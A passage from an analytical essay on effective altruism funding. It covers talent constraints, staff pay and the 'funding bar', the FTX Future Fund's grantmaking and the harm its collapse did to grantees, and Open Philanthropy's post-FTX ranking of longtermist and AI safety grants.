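The shortage of leaders also held down the number of junior jobs. A hypothetical field with ten research leaders, each able to supervise four junior staff, has 40 junior posts. If 160 people want those posts, 120 will be disappointed. Doubling the field's budget wouldn't help them much, because nobody has time to supervise more staff, but an eleventh leader would create four more posts. Leaders can therefore be right that they lack talent even while most applicants are right that jobs are scarce.

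Todd's rough figures for the movement had about the same proportions. He counted around 40 supporting roles, such as research assistants and operations staff, that 80,000 Hours had advertised in its top problem areas over two months, which implied about 240 a year. He guessed that about 1,000 of the movement's 7,400 active members were early in their careers and looking for this kind of job. If nobody else had applied, about one in four of them could have found a post in a year. But outsiders also applied, and people tend to apply for many jobs, so a typical application probably had a much lower chance of success.

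His count was quick and covered more than AI safety. It also left out jobs that organisations never advertised, which may have been fairly common. In the comments, Todd said that most organisations practised "threshold hiring", creating a new role whenever someone was clearly good enough. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt's prediction that a capable new person displaces nobody. But threshold hiring presumably helped people who could work with little supervision much more than it helped new graduates, who needed a mentor.

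Vetting was a further obstacle at the junior level. An organisation had to read applications, set tests and check references to learn which of several hundred applicants met its standard, and the staff best able to do this were usually in the shortest supply. Some suitable people will have missed out because nobody had time to find them.

For these reasons, the phrase "talent-constrained" was misleading for job seekers. By October 2021, Todd regretted it as much as "funding overhang", because it had made jobs sound easy to get.

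### Was pay too low?

When there is a shortage of workers, an economist first asks what employers are paying. Several readers of the 80,000 Hours article asked why donors didn't offer higher pay if they had tens of billions of dollars and valued good employees at many times their salaries.

Todd replied that salaries at many organisations were already good and that the most committed people didn't care much about money. He guessed that doubling pay would increase the pool of talent by only about 10 per cent. In his example, ten employees each earn $100,000 and produce work worth $1 million a year, so the organisation gets $10 million of work for $1 million. If it doubles every salary and gains one more person, it gets $11 million of work for $2.2 million, which means it spends an extra $1.2 million to get an extra $1 million of work.

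The answer changes if people respond more strongly to pay. If a 20 per cent rise attracted the eleventh person, the organisation would spend an extra $320,000 to get another $1 million of work, which is a good deal. Todd put the break-even point at a rise of roughly 80 per cent. He wouldn't have gone that high, because the money might do more good elsewhere, high salaries could damage a charity's reputation, and pay is harder to lower than to raise.

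His critics doubted the 10 per cent figure. One argued that if nine in ten people in the movement really didn't care about money between $50,000 and $200,000 a year, nearly all of its software engineers and consultants would be giving away more than half their income, and far fewer did. Another found it strange that a movement so fond of basic economics resisted it here. Employers who pay below the market rate should expect years of unfilled vacancies, and these organisations had complained for years that they couldn't find staff.

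Todd's best evidence was his own experience of hiring. He thought salary was a key factor in fewer than a fifth of candidates' choices between 80,000 Hours and other organisations. But his estimate covered only people who had applied, not those with children or a mortgage who were put off by the salary. Experienced managers are more likely than new graduates to be in that position, so low pay could have made the shortage worst in the roles that mattered most.

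Todd's example is also hard to apply to the scarce leadership roles, because its result depends on each employee's work being worth $1 million. He valued people in those roles at several million dollars a year. At $3 million each, doubling ten salaries to gain one more leader would bring $3 million of work for an extra $1.2 million. On his own assumptions, big raises for leaders looked worthwhile unless harm to reputation or better uses for the money outweighed the gain. This calculation assumes that enough leaders existed to be attracted.

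The critics were probably right that organisations should have paid somewhat more in 2021, especially for senior staff. The surplus formula also shows why caution was reasonable. At $200,000 per person, the 2021 wage bill would have been $450 million, leaving a surplus of $550 million. With the illustrative $20.7 billion and 9,000 people, the same pay would produce a yearly deficit of $126 million. Donors who had doubled everyone's pay at the peak would have had to cut either pay or jobs soon afterwards.

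### "Overhang" or "bar"

Todd stopped using the term "funding overhang" in July 2022 because it implied that there was a correct amount of funding and that anything more was too much. He thought extra money was always useful, but less so as the total grew.

Ideally, donors would find the bar by ranking every opportunity they will meet over the coming decades by cost-effectiveness and funding them in that order until the money runs out. The bar would be the cost-effectiveness of the last grant they could afford. It falls when donors become richer or expect new donors to join them, and rises when markets crash or someone discovers better projects. Nobody can make such a ranking, so donors have to guess where the bar is.

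Todd guessed that the last dollar spent on longtermist work did 10 units of good in 2015 and 2 at the low point, before the market slide of early 2022 raised the figure to 3. The bar for GiveWell's charities moved much less, from about 10 times as good as cash transfers in 2015 to 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. Todd thought a change by a factor of two would rarely affect anyone's decisions, because the other uncertainties were so large, but a factor of five or ten might. The fivefold fall from 2015 was therefore worth announcing, but he didn't expect the recent rise to change much.

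Matt Boyd, a commenter, defended one meaning of "overhang" by analogy with health budgets. New Zealand's medicines agency ranks drugs by cost-effectiveness and buys down the list until its budget is gone. If it could buy everything worth having and still had money left, it would have an overhang. Todd asked what "worth having" meant, since an agency that has bought everything producing 10 units of benefit per dollar can move on to things producing 1 unit, then a tenth of a unit, and so on. Boyd agreed in theory, but said that in practice only a small number of options have been properly assessed. Once those are funded, the sensible next step is to pay for more assessments.

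Boyd's last point applies well to AI safety. Grantmakers had examined only a few projects and had no ranked list of slightly worse ones to fund next. Someone first had to come up with the next project and someone else had to judge it, and Todd himself had listed both among the roles that were scarce.

Cotton-Barratt replied that people were mixing up two questions: how much more work an extra dollar would produce now, and how much good it would do overall, including in later years. For some key longtermist work, he thought the value of money for producing work now was low enough to call zero. He didn't think its overall value was zero, and offered a very rough figure of 100 "nanodooms" averted per million dollars. This presumably means that $1 million would lower the chance of catastrophe by about one in ten million. Money could also be very useful now and much less useful later, in which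 case donors should borrow in order to give.

Todd was right that the size of a surplus depends on the bar, and that no bar is the natural one. His term is also better for comparing one year with another. But two funders could both have a bar of 3 even if one has spent its whole budget and the other has most of it left and is waiting for better projects. A new donation to the first would pay for another project this year, while a donation to the second would mostly add to its savings. Unlike "bar", "overhang" captures this difference. The difference also matters for anyone estimating how many researchers a donation is worth, because a rate based on what money can do this year will vary much more than one based on what it can do eventually.

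The word "overhang" had already spread by then, largely because of Todd's own article. Vaidehi Agarwalla, another commenter, thought 80,000 Hours tended to popularise a simple idea and later tell people they had taken it too far, as it had with earning to give and talent gaps. Todd partly agreed, but didn't think anyone had chosen the wrong career because of the phrase "funding overhang".

After FTX failed, Todd estimated in *My updates after FTX*, mostly written in January 2023, that both the bar and the value of extra money had roughly doubled since summer 2022. Capital had fallen about threefold, but he thought the bar should rise by less because donors could also expect future donations. If the longtermist bar was 3 in July 2022 and also doubled, it was now about 6, the highest since his series fell from 10. That was a threefold rise from its low point, which by his rule of thumb was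 becoming large enough to change people's decisions.

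## How the FTX Future Fund spent, and what its failure did to grantees

Todd wrote in 2021 that donors had plenty of money but lacked ideas for large projects, people to lead them and grantmakers to judge them. The FTX Future Fund tried to get round all these shortages quickly. When it launched in late February 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give away $1 billion. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0 million of grants in the 16 months from January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*). The Future Fund especially wanted "massively scalable" projects, which could start small and later absorb far more money.

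### Open applications and borrowed judgement

About five people ran the fund, including Nick Beckstead, who came from Open Philanthropy, and the philosopher William MacAskill. A team that small could not find and examine hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of projects by itself. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods the team tested for spending more without a much larger staff.

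For its open call, the FTX Future Fund published a list of projects it would like to see, advertised it on Twitter, and gave people three weeks to apply. It received over 1,700 applications, decided on most of them within about two weeks, and funded 69, or 4 per cent. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten, and about 60 of the 69 awards went to the fifth of applications that scored six or more. Many of the lower-scoring applications had little to do with the fund's aims, so the 4 per cent figure overstates how strict the fund was with serious applicants.

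The other method was regranting, in which the fund gave selected individuals a budget and usually approved the grants they recommended. The Future Fund began with 21 regrantors, and by April it had more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Staff checked their recommendations for possible harm and conflicts of interest, normally within 72 hours. The fund used regrantors because they might know a promising student or founder whom its staff would never meet. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down an offer from a law firm.

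Beckstead and colleagues found the open call slow and distracting, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar. They estimated that about 80 per cent of the regranted money went to projects they would probably have supported on their own judgement. They gave the rest, roughly $6 million, largely because they trusted the regrantors.

The fund had made grants much easier to approve, but someone still had to think of projects to fund. By mid-June, regrantors had used about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for a six-month trial, and over half of them had not recommended any grants. Some were probably busy with their own jobs.

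### The $132 million, and how much of it was for AI

By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The third source of awards in the table is the fund's own staff, who also supported projects they already knew about or came across.

| Method | All awards | All money | AI awards | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
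| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

AI received 29 per cent of the awards but only 15 per cent of the money. The largest category was effective altruism, with $34 million, including about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, likewise reported that tens of millions of dollars went into promoting the movement. The columns of money do not add up exactly because of rounding.

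Forty-one awards of at least $500,000 accounted for $109 million, while the 119 awards below $50,000 totaled about $2 million. One $5 million regrant to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models, probably made up almost half of the money regranted in AI. Smaller grants included $37,500 and $42,600 for two individuals to do AI safety research, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for students to spend a summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety.

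The $20 million leaves out some support for the field. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and provided offices to people working on AI safety, received a $2 million staff-led grant. The only staff-led grant in the AI category was for about $5 million, so the fund must have counted Lightcone's in another category. McAleese's $32 million does not contradict the fund's figure, because it covers grants up to August and he sorted them himself.

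None of these figures shows how much money reached grantees. The Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the $132 million as spent, but Beckstead and colleagues called it the value of grants and investments "made", and some grants were still unpaid in November. That total excluded another $25 million they expected to approve soon. The EA Forum entry on the fund puts its lifetime grants at around $100 million, which might allow for unpaid grants or might just be a rough estimate. The fund probably paid AI safety grantees somewhat less than it awarded them.

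FTX also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, a company that sold AI models as well as doing safety research. This investment was separate from the Future Fund's grants and was 25 times the fund's AI awards up to June 2022. Adding the two would make 2022 look like an extraordinary year for AI safety grants.

Unlike the grants that researchers had already spent on rent and salaries, FTX's Anthropic shares could still be sold after the company collapsed. In a court filing reported by the American Bankruptcy Institute, the bankruptcy estate said that growing interest in AI had greatly increased the shares' value. According to Fortune (2025), the estate's sale of Anthropic holdings in March 2024 raised more than $880 million, which helped repay FTX's customers and other creditors.

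### The argument over free spending

Some members of the movement were uneasy about the new money well before it disappeared. In *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, published in April, Rosenfeld (2022) thought the spending was probably very good overall but worried about how it looked and how it affected people's judgement. Student groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners and all-expenses-paid retreats. He recalled that a few years earlier, members had worried about eating in expensive restaurants because the money could have gone to charity.

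Rosenfeld's worry that money would distort people's judgement is harder to dismiss. He imagined a new student who learns that organisations will pay her to run a longtermist group and fly her to conferences, which gives her a strong reason not to look too closely at the arguments for longtermism. He had met several organisers who were not convinced by longtermism but followed the money anyway, and had heard people talk, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to be effective altruists for a free trip.

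Some readers had the opposite experience. One had taken the movement's earlier reluctance to spend as a sign that its members did not really believe their own arguments. Another, who hired people, heard more candidates ask why an important job paid below the market rate than ask why it paid so much. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal, and nobody seems to have counted how many capable people frugality or generosity kept away.

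MacAskill answered the critics in May 2022 by arguing for "judicious ambition". He thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little than by wasting money. He reasoned that if donors need to find uses for billions, cheap experiments are worth funding even when most fail. In his example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but one reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20 per cent more good per dollar than the funder's next-best option. The experiments cost $10 million, and the discovery is worth an extra $20 million of good.

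The example works only if the funder has the $100 million to spend later. If only $10 million were left, the same discovery would be worth $2 million, and the experiments would have lost money. MacAskill also based his view of how much the movement should spend on the value of its donors' assets. He supposed that the Future Fund might give away $300 million in 2022, and calculated that this would be $1.2 billion less than a year's return on the wealth of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang.

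He conceded that extravagance could repel people who cared most about doing good, that funding could distort what people believed, and that weak projects could continue when they ought to close. He also acknowledged that the total could fall a lot, especially if FTX crashed. But he thought it wise to build up the capacity to spend, since donors could always decide not to use it. This was too optimistic about how easy it would be to change course, because much of that capacity consisted of people who had left other jobs or started degrees.

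Ben Kuhn, replying to both MacAskill and Rosenfeld, thought the bigger danger was grift, by which he meant people seeking the movement's money without sharing its aims. He argued that people who care only about their own advancement put all their effort into it, so they tend to rise faster than people trying to do good. They then prefer colleagues like themselves and keep bad news from whoever is in charge. Kuhn therefore expected the proportion of grifters to grow until they dominated, unless somebody stopped them.

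He had little evidence for his argument. He had heard of people saying that a few right words were enough to get free things, and he knew of one recipient who admitted having a tenuous case by the donors' own standards. Others replied that funders rejected many committed applicants and expected results before renewing a grant. The open call's low acceptance rate supports the first point. The second is a weaker defence of the Future Fund, which lasted only nine months, because many of its grants never came up for renewal.

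Another critic, commenting on MacAskill's essay, feared that easy money would encourage deception, and that the movement might receive surprisingly little of its "pledged" wealth if donors saw people misusing their money and withdrew support. Most of the debate had been about whether recipients could be trusted, but the donor turned out to be the one misusing money.

### November 2022

By 8 November customers were rushing to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which did not have enough money to pay them. Federal prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda, and a court convicted him of fraud in 2023.

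The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to Fortune (2022), although Howcroft dates the announcement to the next day. The five said in their resignation statement that they could no longer process grants and that many grants they had committed to would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

The fund then had no staff left to answer grantees' questions, though its former employees offered to help in their own time. Some grantees had received nothing, some had received part of their grant, and some had received all of it but did not know whether they could keep the money.

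### Promises that nobody would pay

Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The fund had awarded him $158,000 towards fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000 a year. The money had not arrived by November, but he expected it in time for his first bill at the end of term. Howcroft reports that Kettnaker did not at first realise that FTX's troubles affected him when he read about them.

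His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He could not, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February. Lack of money had made him leave in less than three months, although both a university and a funder had judged him worth supporting. However, his subject was related to AI safety rather than part of it, and he had been a doctoral student for only a few weeks.

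Because some grants were paid in instalments, the collapse also harmed grantees in later years. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, had a $5 million grant from Building a Stronger Future, a Bankman-Fried foundation separate from the Future Fund. Fortune (2022) reported that ProPublica had received the first part in February 2022 and expected the rest in April 2023 and April 2024, but that those payments were on hold. An organisation in that position might be able to cover the current month's expenses but still have to cancel hiring planned for the next year.

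Other funders offered help within days. The EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* lists Nonlinear Emergency Funding, announced on 13 November, and Open Philanthropy's call for applications three days later. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had not received their promised money and from people who had received grants but wanted to set the money aside to return it.

### Money that grantees were afraid to spend

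A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's demand for money that the company paid out before it failed. It is meant to stop some people from being paid in full while others with an equal or better claim get little. A researcher who has done nothing wrong can still face a demand. Howcroft explains that under American law, recipients could be ordered to return payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. For FTX, that period began on about 13 August 2022.

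The estate also sought money paid before August, so earlier payments were not necessarily safe. It had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims, longer than many of the fund's grants were supposed to last. A grantee with $40,000 in the bank for a year of research could spend it and risk owing $40,000, or leave it untouched and look for another income, which had much the same effect on the research as never receiving the grant.

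On 5 February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return them by the end of the month, and threatened legal action against those who did not. The request did not mention the Future Fund by name. One American student with a grant of more than $150,000 told Howcroft they were trying to give it back. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million. None had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

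For small grants that was probably a reasonable bet. One observer of the case estimated that the estate's senior lawyers charged about $2,000 an hour, so 12 or 13 hours of their work would cost as much as a $25,000 grant. But nobody could promise a student in early 2023 that the estate would reason this way, and the uncertainty alone made people stop spending.

The FTX estate pursued large recipients. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects, settled in late 2023 and paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount its British and American charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. The payment was equivalent to a fifth of the Future Fund's awards up to June 2022, although some of the money may originally have come from other parts of FTX.

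Some of the money Effective Ventures repaid came from other donors, who had agreed to this use of their gifts. If a charity spends a $1 million FTX grant on salaries and then has to repay it, another donor has to provide the $1 million, which then can't pay for new work. CEARCH thought FTX's grants were more like loans in this sense.

Lightcone had more difficulty settling with the FTX estate. It had received around $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it before the collapse. It offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets and cash, but the estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer and then took legal action. To repay in full, Lightcone would have had to find several million dollars for work it had already done, at a time when other funders were also short of money.

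### Did the money enlarge the field?

At the $200,000 a year per researcher that McAleese's rule of thumb implies, the fund's $20 million for AI would have paid for 100 extra researchers for a year, a very large addition to a field of perhaps 300 at the time. This is an upper limit because some of the money paid for prizes, computing and people who would have been doing the work anyway.

The fund's own staff doubted that much of its money went to projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded. They had expected the best of the grants they chose themselves to "largely get funded anyway", and their experience generally bore this out. Staff-chosen grants made up 55 per cent of the fund's money. At the launch, Beckstead was asked what the fund would add to Open Philanthropy, which already seemed to have more money than projects. He replied under the Future Fund announcement that the two funders'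 work was "highly continuous", and pointed to the open call and regranting as the new elements.

AI does better on this test, because 75 of its 76 awards came through those new elements. The fund's staff thought they would otherwise have missed most of the opportunities that received regrants, but another funder might still have known about them. When readers asked how to reach the anonymous regrantors, one commenter directed them to the Long-Term Future Fund, which would probably have funded some of the Future Fund's small grantees.

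The open call mostly failed to bring in outsiders. Beckstead and colleagues had hoped that sympathetic technology founders would start new projects, but most of the applications they liked came from people already in effective altruism or working on the fund's problems. One reader objected that three weeks was too short to develop a proposal for somebody with a full-time job and no contacts in the movement. Another, who had links to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency, did not hear about the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. The poor response from outsiders may therefore have been due as much to the deadline as to a lack of willing founders.

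Two grants were exceptions, and they are the clearest signs of money attracting new people to AI safety. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators, and the fund singled out his application as one it might not otherwise have considered. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach as many as 100 students over a summer, or about $4,900 each. Nine weeks of training is far from enough to produce a researcher, though, and Beckstead and colleagues thought it was too early to judge.

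Money for people already in the field could also help indirectly. In the discussion after the collapse, a member of Lightcone's leadership said he had preferred FTX's money partly because it left other funders with more to spend elsewhere. This would have enlarged the field if those funders had good applicants waiting. If they already had more money than they could spend well, as many people believed in early 2022, they would have saved most of it.

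Parker Whitfill, a reader of the June update, suggested ways to measure the effect. Because the fund had scored its applicants, it could later compare those just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups should have been about equally promising, so any later difference in their work would mostly reflect the grant. The fund had also chosen some regrantors partly at random, which would have allowed a similar comparison between regrantors with different habits. Both tests would have needed several years of follow-up, but the fund closed within five months of his suggestion.

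## How Open Philanthropy reset its bar after the collapse

### The pause

On 10 November 2022, as FTX was failing, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants. It had no money invested in FTX, so the collapse did not reduce its funds. But the Future Fund had been supporting the same kinds of projects, and these would now need another funder. In *Some comments on recent FTX related events*, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would have more projects to choose from, so it would have to fund a smaller proportion of them. Some would get less money than it would have given them before.

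Karnofsky also had reasons for raising the bar that were unrelated to FTX. A fall in the stock market, and in Meta's shares in particular, had reduced Open Philanthropy's capital. The longtermist community was growing, Open Philanthropy was spending more each year, and he expected both trends to continue. The bar would probably have had to rise somewhat even if FTX had stayed solvent.

The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and the longtermist part of movement-building. Staff still made some urgent grants, mostly small ones that seemed almost certain to clear any new bar, and Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments. People could still apply, but staff would not assess most applications until the pause ended. Karnofsky expected the pause to last about a month. It lasted roughly seven weeks, and he did not announce the end publicly until 30 January 2023.

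Jakob, a reader of the November announcement, thought Open Philanthropy should instead spend a lot more for about a year. A lack of projects ready to start had long limited its longtermist grants. Now there were plenty, many of them already running and vetted by people it trusted. The researchers and ideas were still there and only the money had gone, so he expected each extra dollar to do an unusual amount of good. He also worried that founders who lost their funding overnight would leave the field, and that seeing this would discourage future founders.

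James Ozden replied that the Future Fund had vetted those projects against a lower bar, when money was plentiful. He thought some might never find another funder, and he preferred three-month grants to help people move on. The two views can be reconciled, because a sudden loss of money makes the next dollar more valuable but also leaves more projects unfunded. How much to spend at once depends on how much money will arrive later. Another reader, Denkenberger, pointed out that donors could justify continuing to spend at the 2022 rate if the movement kept recruiting billionaires, but Open Philanthropy planned around the capital it already had.

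### Ranking the old grants

Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, describes how Open Philanthropy chose the new bar. Open Philanthropy first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, plus a number of grants by FTX-linked funders. Each team leader ranked their own team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders but adding some judgements of his own.

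When comparing two grants, rankers were supposed to put first the one Open Philanthropy would choose if it could make only one. This rule favours big grants, because a large grant can do more good in total than a tiny one with slightly better value for money. Karnofsky later decided that impact per dollar was the better test, and suspected that most rankers had used it anyway. The rankers relied on a mix of rough estimates and intuition.

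The rankers sometimes split a grant into parts. The first $1 million for an organisation might rank far above the next $1 million, because the first would pay for the organisation's most important work. A higher bar could therefore shrink a grant without ending it.

Karnofsky divided the finished list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. For any budget, he could now see which past grants Open Philanthropy would still have made. He still needed a budget to compare with the list.

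### How much to spend each year

Karnofsky asked how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. A fund that pays out the same amount at the end of every year needs starting capital equal to the present value of all those payments. This gives a formula for the yearly payment as a share of the starting capital:

share spent = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

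Here r is the yearly return after inflation and n is the number of years. With a 5 per cent return over 20 years, the share is 0.05 / (1 − 0.377), or 8.0 per cent. Over 50 years it is 0.05 / (1 − 0.087), or 5.5 per cent. Both match Karnofsky's figures. He adds that spending a bit under 5 per cent a year would never exhaust the capital, which is also right if the money is spent at the start of each year.

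| Years until the money runs out | Share spent yearly, 5 per cent return | Share spent yearly, 2 per cent return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1 per cent | 21.2 per cent |
| 10 | 13.0 per cent | 11.1 per cent |
| 20 | 8.0 per cent | 6.1 per cent |
| 50 | 5.5 per cent | 3.2 per cent |

Karnofsky thought the difference between spending the money over 20 years and over 50 was not huge. At a 5 per cent return, the shorter period allows 46 per cent more spending a year, but at 2 per cent it allows almost twice as much.

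The split between causes mattered at least as much as the period. Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work, which had historically received about 30 per cent of Open Philanthropy's money, would get 30 to 50 per cent. Moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the longtermist budget by two thirds. Berger explained in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that a shortage of good opportunities had limited longtermist spending more than a shortage of money had. Those areas could now absorb more, but Open Philanthropy's assets had lost almost half their value, so spending on one cause more directly reduced what was left for others.

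Open Philanthropy did not publish the budget in dollars, but it can be roughly estimated. Moskovitz's corrected figures from November 2022 suggested that he and Tuna had about $12.9 billion to give. If 30 per cent of that was for longtermist work, spending it over 20 years would allow about $310 million a year. Haydn Belfield, who commented on Karnofsky's post, counted 142 published longtermist grants worth about $235 million since July 2021, or $157 million a year. That is about half of $310 million, which fits Karnofsky's remark that spending under the new policy could roughly double before it was on track to use up the capital in about 20 years.

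Half of 8 per cent is 4 per cent, less than the assumed 5 per cent return. If that return was realistic, Open Philanthropy's longtermist capital would keep growing at the level of spending it had chosen. It was keeping money for better projects that it expected to find later.

Some readers thought this was much too slow. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't considering spending at least its AI money over 5 to 10 years, given that many people now expected transformative AI sooner. A 10-year schedule would have allowed it to spend 13 per cent a year, more than three times the rate Karnofsky's remark implies. Robi Rahman saw no sense in funding alignment research slowly over 50 years if human-level AI was 20 years away.

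Karnofsky answered in March that expecting transformative AI soon did not settle whether to spend faster. He said money might be especially useful in a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a 10 to 25 per cent chance of AI taking longer was some reason to hold money back. He would have spent faster if the projects just below the bar had looked good enough, but after looking over the ranking he didn't think they did. His answer depended heavily on this judgment, which outsiders could not check.

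### The new bar

After comparing the cost of several possible cut-offs, Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. It would fund a tier 5 grant only under certain conditions, chiefly that investigating it didn't take too much staff time. Two equally good tier 5 projects could therefore get different decisions because one was harder to assess. Staff also had to bear in mind that Open Philanthropy might stop funding tier 5 if better opportunities kept appearing.

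About 40 per cent of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grant money from the previous 18 months would have reached tier 4 or better, and about 70 per cent would have reached tier 5 or better. Karnofsky offered 55 per cent as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have passed the new bar. Belfield asked whether a new project would now have to beat the average recent grant. That is roughly right, since a 55 per cent pass rate puts the bar slightly below the median grant dollar.

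These percentages are weighted by dollars, so a few large grants could have moved them a lot. The ten largest grants in Belfield's list made up more than half of the $235 million. One of them, $38.9 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was a sixth of the total. The share of individual applicants who would have passed might have been quite different. Rubi Hudson, who was thinking of applying, asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, but Karnofsky's percentages don't distinguish between them.

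Karnofsky stressed that he did not consider the other 45 per cent bad grants. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, would not have met the new bar. He said the proposal arrived when FTX's promises made money look abundant. Open Philanthropy later asked Effective Ventures to sell the building. Berger regretted the damage to the movement's reputation, but he did not think falling below the later bar was a big problem in itself. He argued that a funder that had made no such grants before its expected funding halved would have been spending too cautiously.

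### A higher bar without a smaller budget

Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise over the coming years, although only about 55 per cent of its past spending would have met the new bar. This is consistent with his forecast because the percentage describes only past grants, and future spending depends on every project that comes to the funder.

If Open Philanthropy had been making $100 million of grants a year, $55 million of them would pass the new bar. To keep its total the same, it would need another $45 million of projects of that standard, which could come from former FTX grantees and from new people and organisations. Berger estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50 per cent a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At 50 per cent a year, $55 million of such projects would become $100 million in about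 a year and a half, even without FTX's former grantees.

A researcher whose project had only just qualified in 2021 could expect a rejection in 2023, even though Open Philanthropy was spending as much as before. Karnofsky expected to end support for more projects than usual, but said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan for it.

### What 55 per cent leaves out

Todd asked Karnofsky how far the bar had risen, for example whether the last grant Open Philanthropy would make now did two or three times as much good as the last one it would have made before. Karnofsky had no good answer, because the value of longtermist grants was so hard to estimate that he had ranked them instead, and a ranking does not show how much better one grant is than another.

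Dropping the weakest 45 per cent of the grants would barely change the value of the last dollar if they were all about equally good, but could raise it several-fold if a few were excellent and the rest much weaker. The table below assumes that value per dollar falls smoothly from the top of the old list to the bottom, in proportion to a power of the money spent so far.

| How quickly value falls down the list | Rise in the bar if 70 per cent passes | If 55 per cent passes | If 40 per cent passes |
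|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (power of −0.5) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Moderately (power of −1) | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Quickly (power of −2) | 2.0 times | 3.3 times | 6.3 times |

The middle row shows logarithmic returns, where halving the money doubles the value of the last dollar. Berger explained that Open Philanthropy assumes this by default when it lacks clear data. He also thought projects on catastrophic risks varied much more in cost-effectiveness than those in global health, where many lay close to the bar. That is some reason to doubt the top row. But nobody has published the values that would show which row is most accurate.

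Berger made a separate estimate based on the amount of money available. Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Losing that prospect cut its forecast of all future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half, so if returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar should have more than doubled. This is close to Todd's guess that the value of money had roughly doubled since summer 2022. The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both men reasoned mainly from how much money had disappeared and neither measured what marginal grants were achieving.

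### Why Karnofsky started from a budget

Karnofsky agreed that, in theory, he should have started by estimating how much each present and future grant would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. He had tried this and seen others try, but had never trusted the results enough to let them overrule his informal judgement. Improving the estimates would take a lot of staff time, which he preferred to spend on finding and assessing grants.

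Berger reported that Open Philanthropy had roughly doubled its bar for global health grants, to the equivalent of about $50 for an extra year of healthy life. It could not be as exact about longtermist grants, because they had no comparable unit that staff trusted.

Starting from a budget was probably sensible, given how little anyone knew about the value of individual grants. But a jump in Meta's share price, or a new split between causes, could then lower the bar without anyone learning anything new about AI safety research.

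### The unpublished tiers

Several readers wanted to see the list. One, posting as weeatquince, pointed out that GiveWell says openly which charities meet its standard. People starting a longtermist organisation could only guess what Open Philanthropy would support, which discouraged some potential founders. Publishing the tiers would also let other funders look for gaps and critics challenge the ranking.

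Another reader, Aleks_K, worried that people would treat a single grant's tier as a verdict on the whole organisation, and would do so without most of the evidence behind it. Jason, another commenter, added that staff had ranked the grants quickly and had probably taken the most care near the likely cut-off, so he would trust a tier only to within one level in either direction.

Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was happy for Open Philanthropy to publish Rethink's tier, even if it was poor. Oliver Habryka said the same for Lightcone. Jonas Vollmer first volunteered the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for young people, but changed his mind because he expected readers to misinterpret the tiers. He still wanted to know the fellowship's tier privately. Telling grantees their tiers in private seems the best compromise, because it would have helped them judge their chances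 of renewal without creating a public ranking.

Karnofsky said he could not describe the bar in much detail publicly because Open Philanthropy defined it by comparison with particular grants. Its grantmakers knew those grants well enough to use them as a standard, but applicants did not. He could only encourage applicants to apply if in doubt, since strong applicants sometimes underestimated their applications.

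### What Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $46 million in AI safety grants for 2023 in Open Philanthropy's database. That was about 6 per cent of the more than $750 million the organisation was by then giving away each year.

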